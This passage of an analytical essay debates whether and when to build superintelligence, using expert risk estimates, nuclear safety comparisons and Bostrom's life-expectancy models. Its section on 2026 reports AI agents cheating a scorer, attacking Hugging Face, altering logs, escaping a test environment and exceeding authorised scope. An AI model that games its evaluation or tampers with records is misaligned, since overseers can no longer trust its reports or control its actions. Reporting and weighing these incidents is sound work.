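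People inside the companies often give higher figures. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, which he considers absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees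 through its own contacts, and those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes.

These people know things about unreleased models that outsiders do not. But they have also read the same essays and worked with one another for years, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than ten independent measurements. People can also believe in the risk without supporting a slowdown. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, even though more than a third of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

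### The limits that apply to nuclear power

Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be wholly inconsistent with how society treats other dangers. They write that strict precautions are routine, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals provide a check on those ratios. One goal is that a reactor should add no more than a thousandth to a neighbour's existing risk of dying in an accident. That limit works out at about one in two million a year. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 per cent a year for every person on Earth, or 20,000 times the limit. Even the experts' lower figures are well above it. In the rapid scenario, they gave a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by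 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Spread evenly over the years and over everyone alive, that is roughly a one in 5,000 chance of dying each year, or about 400 times the limit.

The gap between the two risks is smaller if we count disasters instead of deaths. US regulators want each reactor's chance of a large early release of radioactivity to be below about one in 100,000 a year. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met that standard, there would be a large release somewhere about every 230 years, or a chance of 0.4 per cent a year. The assumed yearly risk from ASI is more than twice that, rather than hundreds of times greater. The main differences are that an ASI disaster would kill far more people and leave nobody to rebuild.

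There are two good objections to applying nuclear risk limits to ASI. Reactor engineers estimate the chance of rare accidents partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas the figures for ASI are opinions. An AI company could also say it is unfair to be held to a number nobody can measure. But a nuclear regulator would not give a licence to a company that said it had no idea whether its reactor was safe, so not knowing the risk is a weak defence for AI companies.

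The other, stronger objection is that nuclear limits are strict partly because there are other ways to make electricity. People accept much greater dangers when the alternative is worse, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. So the nuclear standard shows that no ordinary safety regulator would allow a company to impose this risk on its neighbours, but not that humanity should refuse the risk however large the benefit.

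### What happened in 2026

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

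Each agent was supposed to take a test of hacking skill on its own. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. Others tried to alter the logs of what they had done.

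This is good evidence for MIRI's claim about goals. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the problems, but many agents pursued whatever would pass the scorer. It also looks like a mild form of instrumental convergence, because agents with a trivial aim went after credentials, shared infrastructure and another company's data without being told to.

Other findings are more favorable to the optimists. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool a scoring program, and the most severe deception of people that the investigators found was something like a misleading description attached to malicious code. People discovered the attack and learned from it. According to the argument about irreversibility, we cannot count on failures being recoverable in this way. MIRI could answer that these agents were easy to catch because they were not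 very clever, and that a superintelligence would not leave its plans on a message board. The investigation was also narrow, since OpenAI and the investigators agreed to cover only the agents' conduct during one week in July, although agents had been using such boards since May.

The break-in is one of many cases of AI agents misbehaving. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But companies run enormous numbers of agents, and nobody can calculate the rate of such incidents without knowing how many.

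In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. One of the best-funded developers could not make a commercial product stay reliably within its limits in time for the planned launch, though it did find the problem before release and held the model back because of it.

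All of this concerns systems that people could still switch off. Their misbehaviour has shown that today's training does not reliably produce the conduct developers want, but it cannot show whether an ASI's goals would be slightly off or lethal. Good behaviour would not settle the question either, because an aligned system and a misaligned one waiting for its chance would both behave well.

### Why others think alignment is tractable

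Some researchers think the comparison with evolution is a bad one. In a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that evolution couldn't look inside a brain or edit it, whereas developers can read and change every weight in a network. They also argued that training corrects a model directly and constantly, in whatever situations the developers choose, and that language models learn a great deal about human values from text long before they could do much harm. On this view, developers have to make a system act on values it already understands, which is far easier than building values from nothing.

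That is a serious reply to the claim that training would produce alien goals, but it gives less reason to think the methods would keep working on a system smarter than its supervisors. Researchers can read every weight without understanding what the weights do. And the agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face even though they presumably knew that nobody wanted them to.

Developers also rate the danger from their own models as low. In October 2025 Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the answer, judged that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. Its two main reasons were that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and that it was not capable enough to carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. The second reason would not apply to a superintelligence, so a low rating for a current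 model can be accurate without being a reason to expect a superintelligence to be safe.

A more ambitious hope is that AI will do the alignment research. Anthropic has been developing automated alignment researchers, AI agents that run alignment experiments themselves. If thousands of them could do good work quickly, the research that MIRI thinks will take generations might take only a few years, and the argument from lack of time would be much weaker. MIRI considers it unsound to plan on aligning an ASI with the help of unaligned AI. It is hard to know whether the agents' work is good. People can check an experiment that has a measurable result, but nobody can measure how well a method for controlling superintelligence works until a superintelligence exists. The Hugging Face agents also put much of their effort into deceiving the scorer.

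Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic complaint. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Her criticism is fair for the near-certain version of the argument, which treats a model's misbehaviour as confirmation but discounts good behaviour because it may be temporary. But if observing weak systems cannot teach us much about an ASI, the optimists cannot be confident either. That leaves a wide range of reasonable estimates, and 10 per cent is well within it.

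### Power, control and consent

Even if developers solved alignment and an ASI did exactly what its owner asked, it would matter who owned it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to obey, but an obedient ASI could do their jobs.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 24 dangers. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, they put the chance that AI-driven concentration of power would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 18 per cent, and still above 10 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions. The study's examples of a catastrophe include a loss of $100 billion, so a catastrophe in this sense could fall far short of tyranny. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts specifically about authoritarianism. The median expert saw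 a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

Alignment research would not help with any of this, and in one respect it makes things worse, because an obedient ASI is more useful to a dictator. The usual remedies for concentrated power are political, such as laws, competition or shared ownership. Anyone who uses this argument for abstention has to explain why those remedies would fail.

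People could also lose control of public life without anyone seizing it, by handing it over to AI, as Mowshowitz warns. David Krueger told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. Each decision to delegate may be sensible, because the AI is faster or makes fewer mistakes. But after enough decisions had been delegated, elections would still take place, while the winners would have little left to decide and might not understand the advice they were following. This risk is the best reason for a permanent ban, because it applies even to an ASI that works as intended. Whether it is a strong enough reason depends on how much self-government is worth compared with better results. A society could also reserve some decisions for humans by law, though it would have to keep doing so while its rivals let AI make theirs.

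Another argument concerns consent. A few thousand people at a handful of companies are taking a risk on behalf of more than eight billion others, most of whom have never had a say. On this view, people may accept a serious danger for themselves, as a patient does before a risky operation, but they may not accept it for everyone else. The Statement on Superintelligence includes strong public buy-in among its conditions for this reason. The objection would remain even if the risk were well below 10 per cent.

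Public opinion is less clear than campaigners on either side suggest. In a September poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 65 per cent thought US companies should pace development even if China would not agree to do the same, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. These answers fit Amodei's plan better than a ban, but the polls concern AI in general, and someone who wants to keep chatbots may well not want superintelligence.

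Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the people at risk. No one has held a vote among the other 96 per cent, and it is hard to see how anyone could. If consent requires everyone to agree, it would forbid almost any large project, including a worldwide moratorium, since people with fatal diseases that an ASI might cure have not agreed to wait.

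## What would people alive today lose if it were not built?

People dying of a disease that an ASI might cure have a reason to object to a moratorium. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and illness. If an aligned ASI could keep many of them alive, refusing to build one would also lead to deaths.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked this argument out in the most detail. That surprised some of his readers, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people take extinction by AI seriously. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery, but the disease will be fatal without it. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building ASI and playing Russian roulette, because anyone who refuses to play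 Russian roulette is safe. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

Bostrom's argument takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, human extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths of the eight billion people alive today. He left the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in the future, for later work that he says might never get done.

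### Building it now or never

Bostrom first compares launching ASI immediately with never launching it. Without ASI, he estimates that the average person would live 40 more years, roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with an aligned ASI, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At a constant yearly risk, average remaining life is one divided by the risk, so people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

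If launching ASI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years with ASI and 40 years without it. Building it gives the longer expected life when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If ASI added only 20 years, because ageing turned out to be very hard to stop, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Economic benefits raise the limit. Bostrom represents them by counting a year of life after ASI as worth more than a year now. If it is worth twice as much, the limit rises from 33 to 67 per cent.

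The limit also depends on whether a year of life several centuries from now matters as much as next year. Economists often apply a discount rate, which shrinks the value of a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year people must wait for it. With a discount rate *r* and a yearly risk of death *m*, a lifetime is worth 1/(*r* + *m*) years. Writing *m*₀ for the risk without ASI (1/40) and *m*₁ for the risk with it (1/1,400), the limit becomes

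1 − (*r* + *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀).

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the 40 years are worth about 18 years and the 1,400 years about 33, so the limit drops from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. Bostrom does not give the 44 per cent figure, but it follows from his assumptions. Only the top row of the table below is his. The other rows repeat the calculation with different discount rates.

| Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk if people live 1,400 more years | Highest acceptable risk if people live 60 more years |
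|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 21% |
| 3% | 44% | 15% |
| 5% | 32% | 11% |

Every figure is above 10 per cent, the level of risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. So even on the least favourable of these assumptions, someone who cares only about people now alive and puts the risk at 10 per cent should prefer building ASI now to never building it. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban. But a quarter of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 25 per cent or more, and for them the choice depends on how much extra life they expect and how much they value its later centuries.

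### How long it would be worth waiting

Most supporters of abstention want a moratorium, so the more important comparison is between launching now and launching later. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime.

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, waiting a year lowers it by one percentage point. In Bostrom's model, one person in forty dies during that year, and 80 per cent of them would have survived an immediate launch, so those deaths lower the chance of survival by two percentage points. This outweighs the reduction in risk, so launching immediately gives the longer expected life.

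If the risk falls at a rate *s*, the gain and the loss balance when the risk equals

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*).

The formula includes *m*₁ because people still live through the year they spend waiting. It is a rearrangement of the one in Bostrom's first appendix. With *s* at 5 per cent, it gives a limit of about 32 per cent. If the risk started at 50 per cent, people would do best to wait almost nine years, until it had fallen to that limit, and then launch.

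These are some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with no discounting:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
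| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom's formula gives short waits when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. For a starting risk of 10 per cent, the wait is no more than about 19 months at any rate of progress. A halt of several decades, which Scher and colleagues think may be necessary, would lose far more life than it saved.

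The death rate in Bostrom's model is much too high for judging short waits. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year, but the model uses a rate of one in forty, or 2.5 per cent. Bostrom gets the higher figure by spreading deaths evenly over time, so that the average person has 40 years left. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die later than this implies. The error hardly affects the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, because that depends on the average length of life.

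At the real death rate, a year's delay in the example above loses about 0.6 percentage points and still gains one, so waiting is better. The limit falls from 32 per cent to about 12 per cent. This correction uses Bostrom's formula but is not his. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, so the correction supports a moratorium of several years more strongly than one of many decades. Still, it reverses the answer for a risk of 20 per cent, which is close to the mean estimate in the AI Impacts survey.

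### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

When Bostrom adds discounting to his basic model, longer waits generally become worthwhile, because the distant centuries of life that ASI might add count for less. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years. The effect can reverse if life after ASI would be much better than life today, since impatient people then want the better life sooner.

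Extra years of life may also be worth less and less. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He therefore uses a formula in which each extra year adds slightly less value than the one before, with the strength of the effect taken from health economics research. This slightly lengthens the best wait in most cases. If life after ASI is twice as good and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the best wait for a risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year rises from 6.7 years to 8.4.

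The adjustment is mild. Someone with the preferences in his formula would refuse the coin toss but accept a 60 per cent chance of winning, and many people would surely want much better odds. The research behind the adjustment also concerns lifespans of ordinary length, and nobody knows how people would value a ninth century of life.

Safety research may speed up once AGI exists, and this is the complication that matters most for policy. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to help with their work. Bostrom does not draw a sharp line between AGI and superintelligence. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months after AGI arrives, then by 25 per cent over the following year, by 5 or 10 per cent a year for the next five years, and by 2 per cent a year from then on. The first two stages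 together cut the risk by almost half.

Under these assumptions, a short pause between reaching AGI and deploying it is usually best. Suppose AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 50 per cent and five years if it starts at 95 per cent. If developers could reach AGI sooner, the best plan for starting risks of 20 or 50 per cent would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

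Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI but be ready to slow down just before deploying it at scale, when extra time is most useful.

The figure of 1.3 years recurs in his results because he assumes the two fast stages last that long. The case for a pause of about a year therefore depends on the guess that the easy gains take about a year, and nobody has experience aligning an AGI.

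Scher and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, a halt well before anyone has an AGI that can automate AI research. The main disagreement is over whether people could safely keep a finished AGI while they studied it. In Bostrom's model, the AGI cannot cause a catastrophe until its developers launch it, but in July OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to contain them. A long pause at this late stage would also need rivals' cooperation, since Bostrom puts the leading developer only a few months ahead.

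He also considers a version in which nobody knows the risk but developers can test for it. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, with an average of 50 per cent. Developers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of failing each test. Such tests are good at exposing a very dangerous system but cannot reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

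Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios because developers can launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures. In the scenario with AGI five years away and 5 per cent yearly progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. But this version assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. If MIRI is right that a misaligned ASI would behave well until it could take over, the most dangerous system might pass every test.

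Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", because nobody controls when ASI arrives and a badly designed pause could make things worse. He has also advised readers not to dwell too much on the specific numbers.

### Who would gain most from an early launch

The best launch date depends on the person. An 85-year-old with heart failure may not live through a five-year wait, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from abundance. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

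Many moral philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. On this view, the wishes of the old, sick and poor should count for more, which makes the best date for building superintelligence earlier.

One could object that a person of 85 has already had a full life, and that a child who dies in an AI catastrophe loses much more. Bostrom agrees that if years beyond about 70 added little, the best date for ASI would be much later. But he thinks people undervalue old age because it now usually comes with illness and loneliness, which ASI might cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

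His argument about the poor is weaker because it assumes that they would receive the benefits. Suppose only one person in ten got the life-extending treatment and everyone else lived as long as they do now. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would then be 176 years, so building would still raise the average at any risk below 77 per cent. But nine people in ten would have risked their lives and gained nothing. The poorest would probably be among them, unless governments or the ASI's owners chose otherwise.

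### What the critics say

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls its restriction to living people a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom has said in online discussion that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that each part's implications are worth working out. This is a normal way to do philosophy, and Bostrom has written several well-known papers that start from the impersonal view. But Häggström is right that politicians could easily quote the surgery comparison without the qualification.

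Häggström's better objection is that most people do not want this gamble. He imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that most would think the question crazy rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. He has no survey to support this, though it sounds right. If he is right, an early launch would force people into a gamble they would refuse. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, and he complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent at all.

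Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that analysing a choice about surgery is useful even though the patient decides, and that the same is true of ASI, whoever decides. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer the objection about consent, because a launch would expose people to the risk even if they had refused it.

Other critics have accused Bostrom of endorsing a 97 per cent chance of human extinction. One reader pointed to a footnote in which the risk in the model can also represent the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 more years of life would be a slight improvement, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years, two more than the average person has left. Almost everyone would find this conclusion monstrous, but the reader added that a 97 per cent chance of extinction is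 worse if one cares even a little about the future, since it would probably leave no survivors.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy up to that level of risk, not that the risk is acceptable. He also said there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress. Both points are reasonable, but the example still shows that average life expectancy is a poor guide when a policy could kill most people, and his more elaborate models still rely largely on that measure.

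The model also leaves out any outcome worse than death. Several readers raised the possibility of an ASI that obeys a cruel ruler, who could use the same medical technology that offers a 1,400-year life to keep people in servitude for centuries. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned ASI might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable.

The most damaging criticism concerns children and descendants. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of their own healthy years leaves this out. Bostrom's paper does discuss concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because an old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may prefer an earlier one for hers.

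Other wishes may cancel out among people who are already alive, but no opposing wish cancels the wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom argued in the discussion that most voters and governments give little weight to people who might live in the distant future. His critics answered that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived out happy lives. Both claims can be true, because a person can care little about what happens in the year 3000 and still care a lot that humanity exists then.

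Even a modest concern for descendants would considerably delay the best launch date. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the selfish choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch after almost nine years, at a risk of 32 per cent. Giving up a tenth of the resulting life expectancy allows a wait of nearly 22 years, which lowers the risk to about 16 per cent. So people who care mainly about themselves, and only a little about the future, could still reasonably want a two-decade moratorium.

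### Could medicine improve enough without ASI?

Some of the benefits Bostrom expects from ASI might come without it. He accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would change his answer about when to launch it. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. Fewer people would then die during that wait than during a ten-year wait at today's death rates.

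A reader writing as DaystarEld pointed out that the paper models safety progress in eight detailed scenarios but never estimates how likely medical treatments are to make death rates plummet. It shows only how the best pause would change if they did. The omission is serious because how much people would lose from a long moratorium depends on what medicine can do in the meantime.

When another reader brought up cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, Bostrom said that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make longer waits worthwhile, but that longevity medicine had advanced slowly. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late. In the paper he doubts that such AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people worldwide. An ASI's clearest advantage over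 narrower AI is in discovering treatments, but those treatments would presumably face the same delays, unless the ASI could predict their effects well enough to replace the trials. In his model, however, the death rate drops as soon as the ASI launches.

Modest medical progress would not settle the question. If ordinary medicine raised average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit in the earlier example would fall from 32 per cent to 24 per cent. Average remaining life would have to reach about 75 years to bring the limit below 20 per cent.

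Some people who are wary of superintelligence want companies to use the AI they already have against disease. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, made one such proposal in Townhall in November 2026. He cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to run models for any practical purpose, and says the rest goes towards recursive self-improvement. He wants a second White House accord in which developers promise at least 75 per cent of their computing power to businesses, researchers and ordinary users. The evaluators who are already supposed to work inside the companies could check that they keep the promise.

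Thayer also wants the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, to cure cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, and developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to the programme. He calls the goal "very doable" because he thinks computation may now be the main obstacle in medical research, but he gives no evidence for this. The deadline, a little over two years away, is not credible. Cancer is many different diseases, and a single new drug often spends longer than that in clinical trials. He concedes that Americans are entitled to ask which diseases have been cured since Amodei wrote about the medical promise of AI in 2024.

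The 75 per cent rule would not guarantee much medical benefit either, since a company could comply by selling more chatbots. It might still slow the race to superintelligence while leaving researchers with plenty of computing power. Thayer does not want abstention, because he thinks the United States must keep pace with China.

How much medical progress people would lose if ASI were not built depends on what the law bans. A ban that covered only ASI would still allow specialised medical models and general models about as capable as today's. The limit on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose would deprive medical researchers of better general models. The Sanders–Casar bill could also affect medicine more than its title suggests, since its ban on AI that can help design biological or chemical weapons might cover a model that is very good at designing drugs.

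## Does counting future generations favour waiting or building?

On the impersonal view, human extinction would be much worse than eight billion deaths, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have come later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives that could be. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and that a very advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each one. On those assumptions, every second of delay in settling the stars prevents more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ a second.

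Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, although this argument seems to favour building ASI as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades uses up a tiny fraction of the time available, whereas extinction loses all of it. He reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years. He added that people who care mainly about those already alive should give speed more weight, because today's people have to live long enough to benefit. His 2026 paper on life expectancy is therefore consistent with the earlier one.

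The 10-million-year figure can mislead, though, because it includes only the time lost to delay. Humanity could also die out during the delay, for example in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* argues that ASI could reduce most other existential risks, including those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, so postponing it could leave people exposed to them for longer.

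### The best wait when only extinction counts

A simple model can weigh the two dangers against each other. Suppose humanity has a chance *b* of dying out each year from causes other than ASI, and an aligned ASI would end that danger. Launching an ASI causes extinction with probability *p*, which safety research reduces at a rate *s*. The chance of a good outcome after waiting *t* years is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

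e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*).

At any point, one more year of waiting makes the launch safer by about *s* × *p*. It also costs about *b* × (1 − *p*), the chance that some other disaster strikes before a launch that would have succeeded. The best time to launch is when the gain has shrunk to the size of the loss:

*s* × *p* / (1 − *p*) = *b*.

Suppose the ASI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its value each year, while the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The first year of waiting then adds one percentage point to humanity's chance of survival through lower ASI risk, and takes away less than a tenth of a point through background risk. Waiting continues to improve the overall chance for about 46 years, until the ASI risk has fallen to 2 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other background risks.

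| Yearly background risk | Best wait | ASI risk at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 181 years | 0.002% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 46 years | 2% | 94% |
| 0.2% | 33 years | 4% | 90% |
| 1% | 3.6 years | 17% | 80% |
| 1.25% or more | None | 20% | 80% |

With the same starting risk and safety progress, the best plan in Bostrom's person-affecting model is to launch at once, or after about ten years with his death rate corrected. His formula is nearly the same as the impersonal one, but it counts every death as a loss, and at today's rate nearly three billion people would die during a 46-year wait. On the impersonal view, other people replace those who die, so only extinction is a permanent loss.

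### How good are the numbers?

Published estimates of background risk are few and weak. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites two. One, by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the record of past natural catastrophes and on how long mammal species typically survive. The other, 0.1 per cent a year, comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Stern assumed this figure to allow for extinction when choosing how heavily to discount the future.

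The second figure is 870 times the first, and nearly all of the difference comes from dangers that people have created, which have hardly any track record. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. Its chance of surviving that long would have been 92 per cent if the background risk were 0.1 per cent a year, and still 45 per cent if it were 1 per cent. We therefore cannot infer from survival so far whether the best wait is 46 years or less than four. But *b* should include only disasters that humanity would never recover from and that an aligned ASI would prevent. Many nuclear wars would leave survivors who could rebuild, which is a reason to use a lower figure and wait longer.

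Background risk may also rise during the wait. Bostrom expects it to grow as other powerful technologies appear, and he thinks AI slightly short of AGI could spread new bioweapons or set off a major war. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and doubles every decade, the best wait drops from 46 years to about 20, and the ASI risk at launch is about 7 per cent. A moratorium might leave some of this danger in place because, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a pause removes the danger of moving to stronger models but not the danger from models already in use.

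The rate of safety progress is just as uncertain. According to Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. In his main scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months, a rate he fitted to the judgments of the AI Futures Project. At 5 per cent a year, halving the danger would take about 14 years. If researchers could work at the faster rate, the best wait with a background risk of 0.1 per cent would be a little over two years. If they reduced the danger by less than 0.4 per cent a year, for instance because the moratorium kept them from studying the models they needed, it would be best to launch at once.

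Underestimating the background risk would do more harm than overestimating safety research. If governments commit to a 46-year moratorium and safety research achieves nothing, the chance of a good outcome falls from 80 per cent to 76 per cent. If research goes as planned but the background risk turns out to be 1 per cent a year, the chance falls to 62 per cent. A long moratorium is therefore a reasonable gamble on safety research, but only if the background risk is fairly low. Governments could reduce both losses by reviewing the moratorium every few years instead of fixing its length in advance.

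### Growth and extinction

Future people would also be much richer with ASI, if it went well. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk that wealth would justify. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. Dividing the growth rate by the extinction risk gives 10, so another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of consumption. For the average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, and once it reaches 10 they should stop using AI.

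When people should stop using AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being and the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year, they should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At 2 per cent a year, they should stop immediately, because 10 divided by 2 is less than six. Economists often assume instead that money can raise well-being only up to a ceiling. Under a common version of that assumption, people should stop after four and a half years even if the risk is 1 per cent a year, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Jones calls his 1 and 2 per cent figures "completely made up".

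Longer lives are the exception because they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away, and extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra money does. If AI greatly reduced death rates, even people who gave the future a lot of weight could reasonably accept large risks in his model.

In a 2023 talk summarised by Markus Academy (2023), Jones said AI differs fundamentally from nuclear technology because its risk of extinction comes with incredible potential benefits. Abolishing nuclear weapons would not mean giving up a 55-fold rise in living standards.

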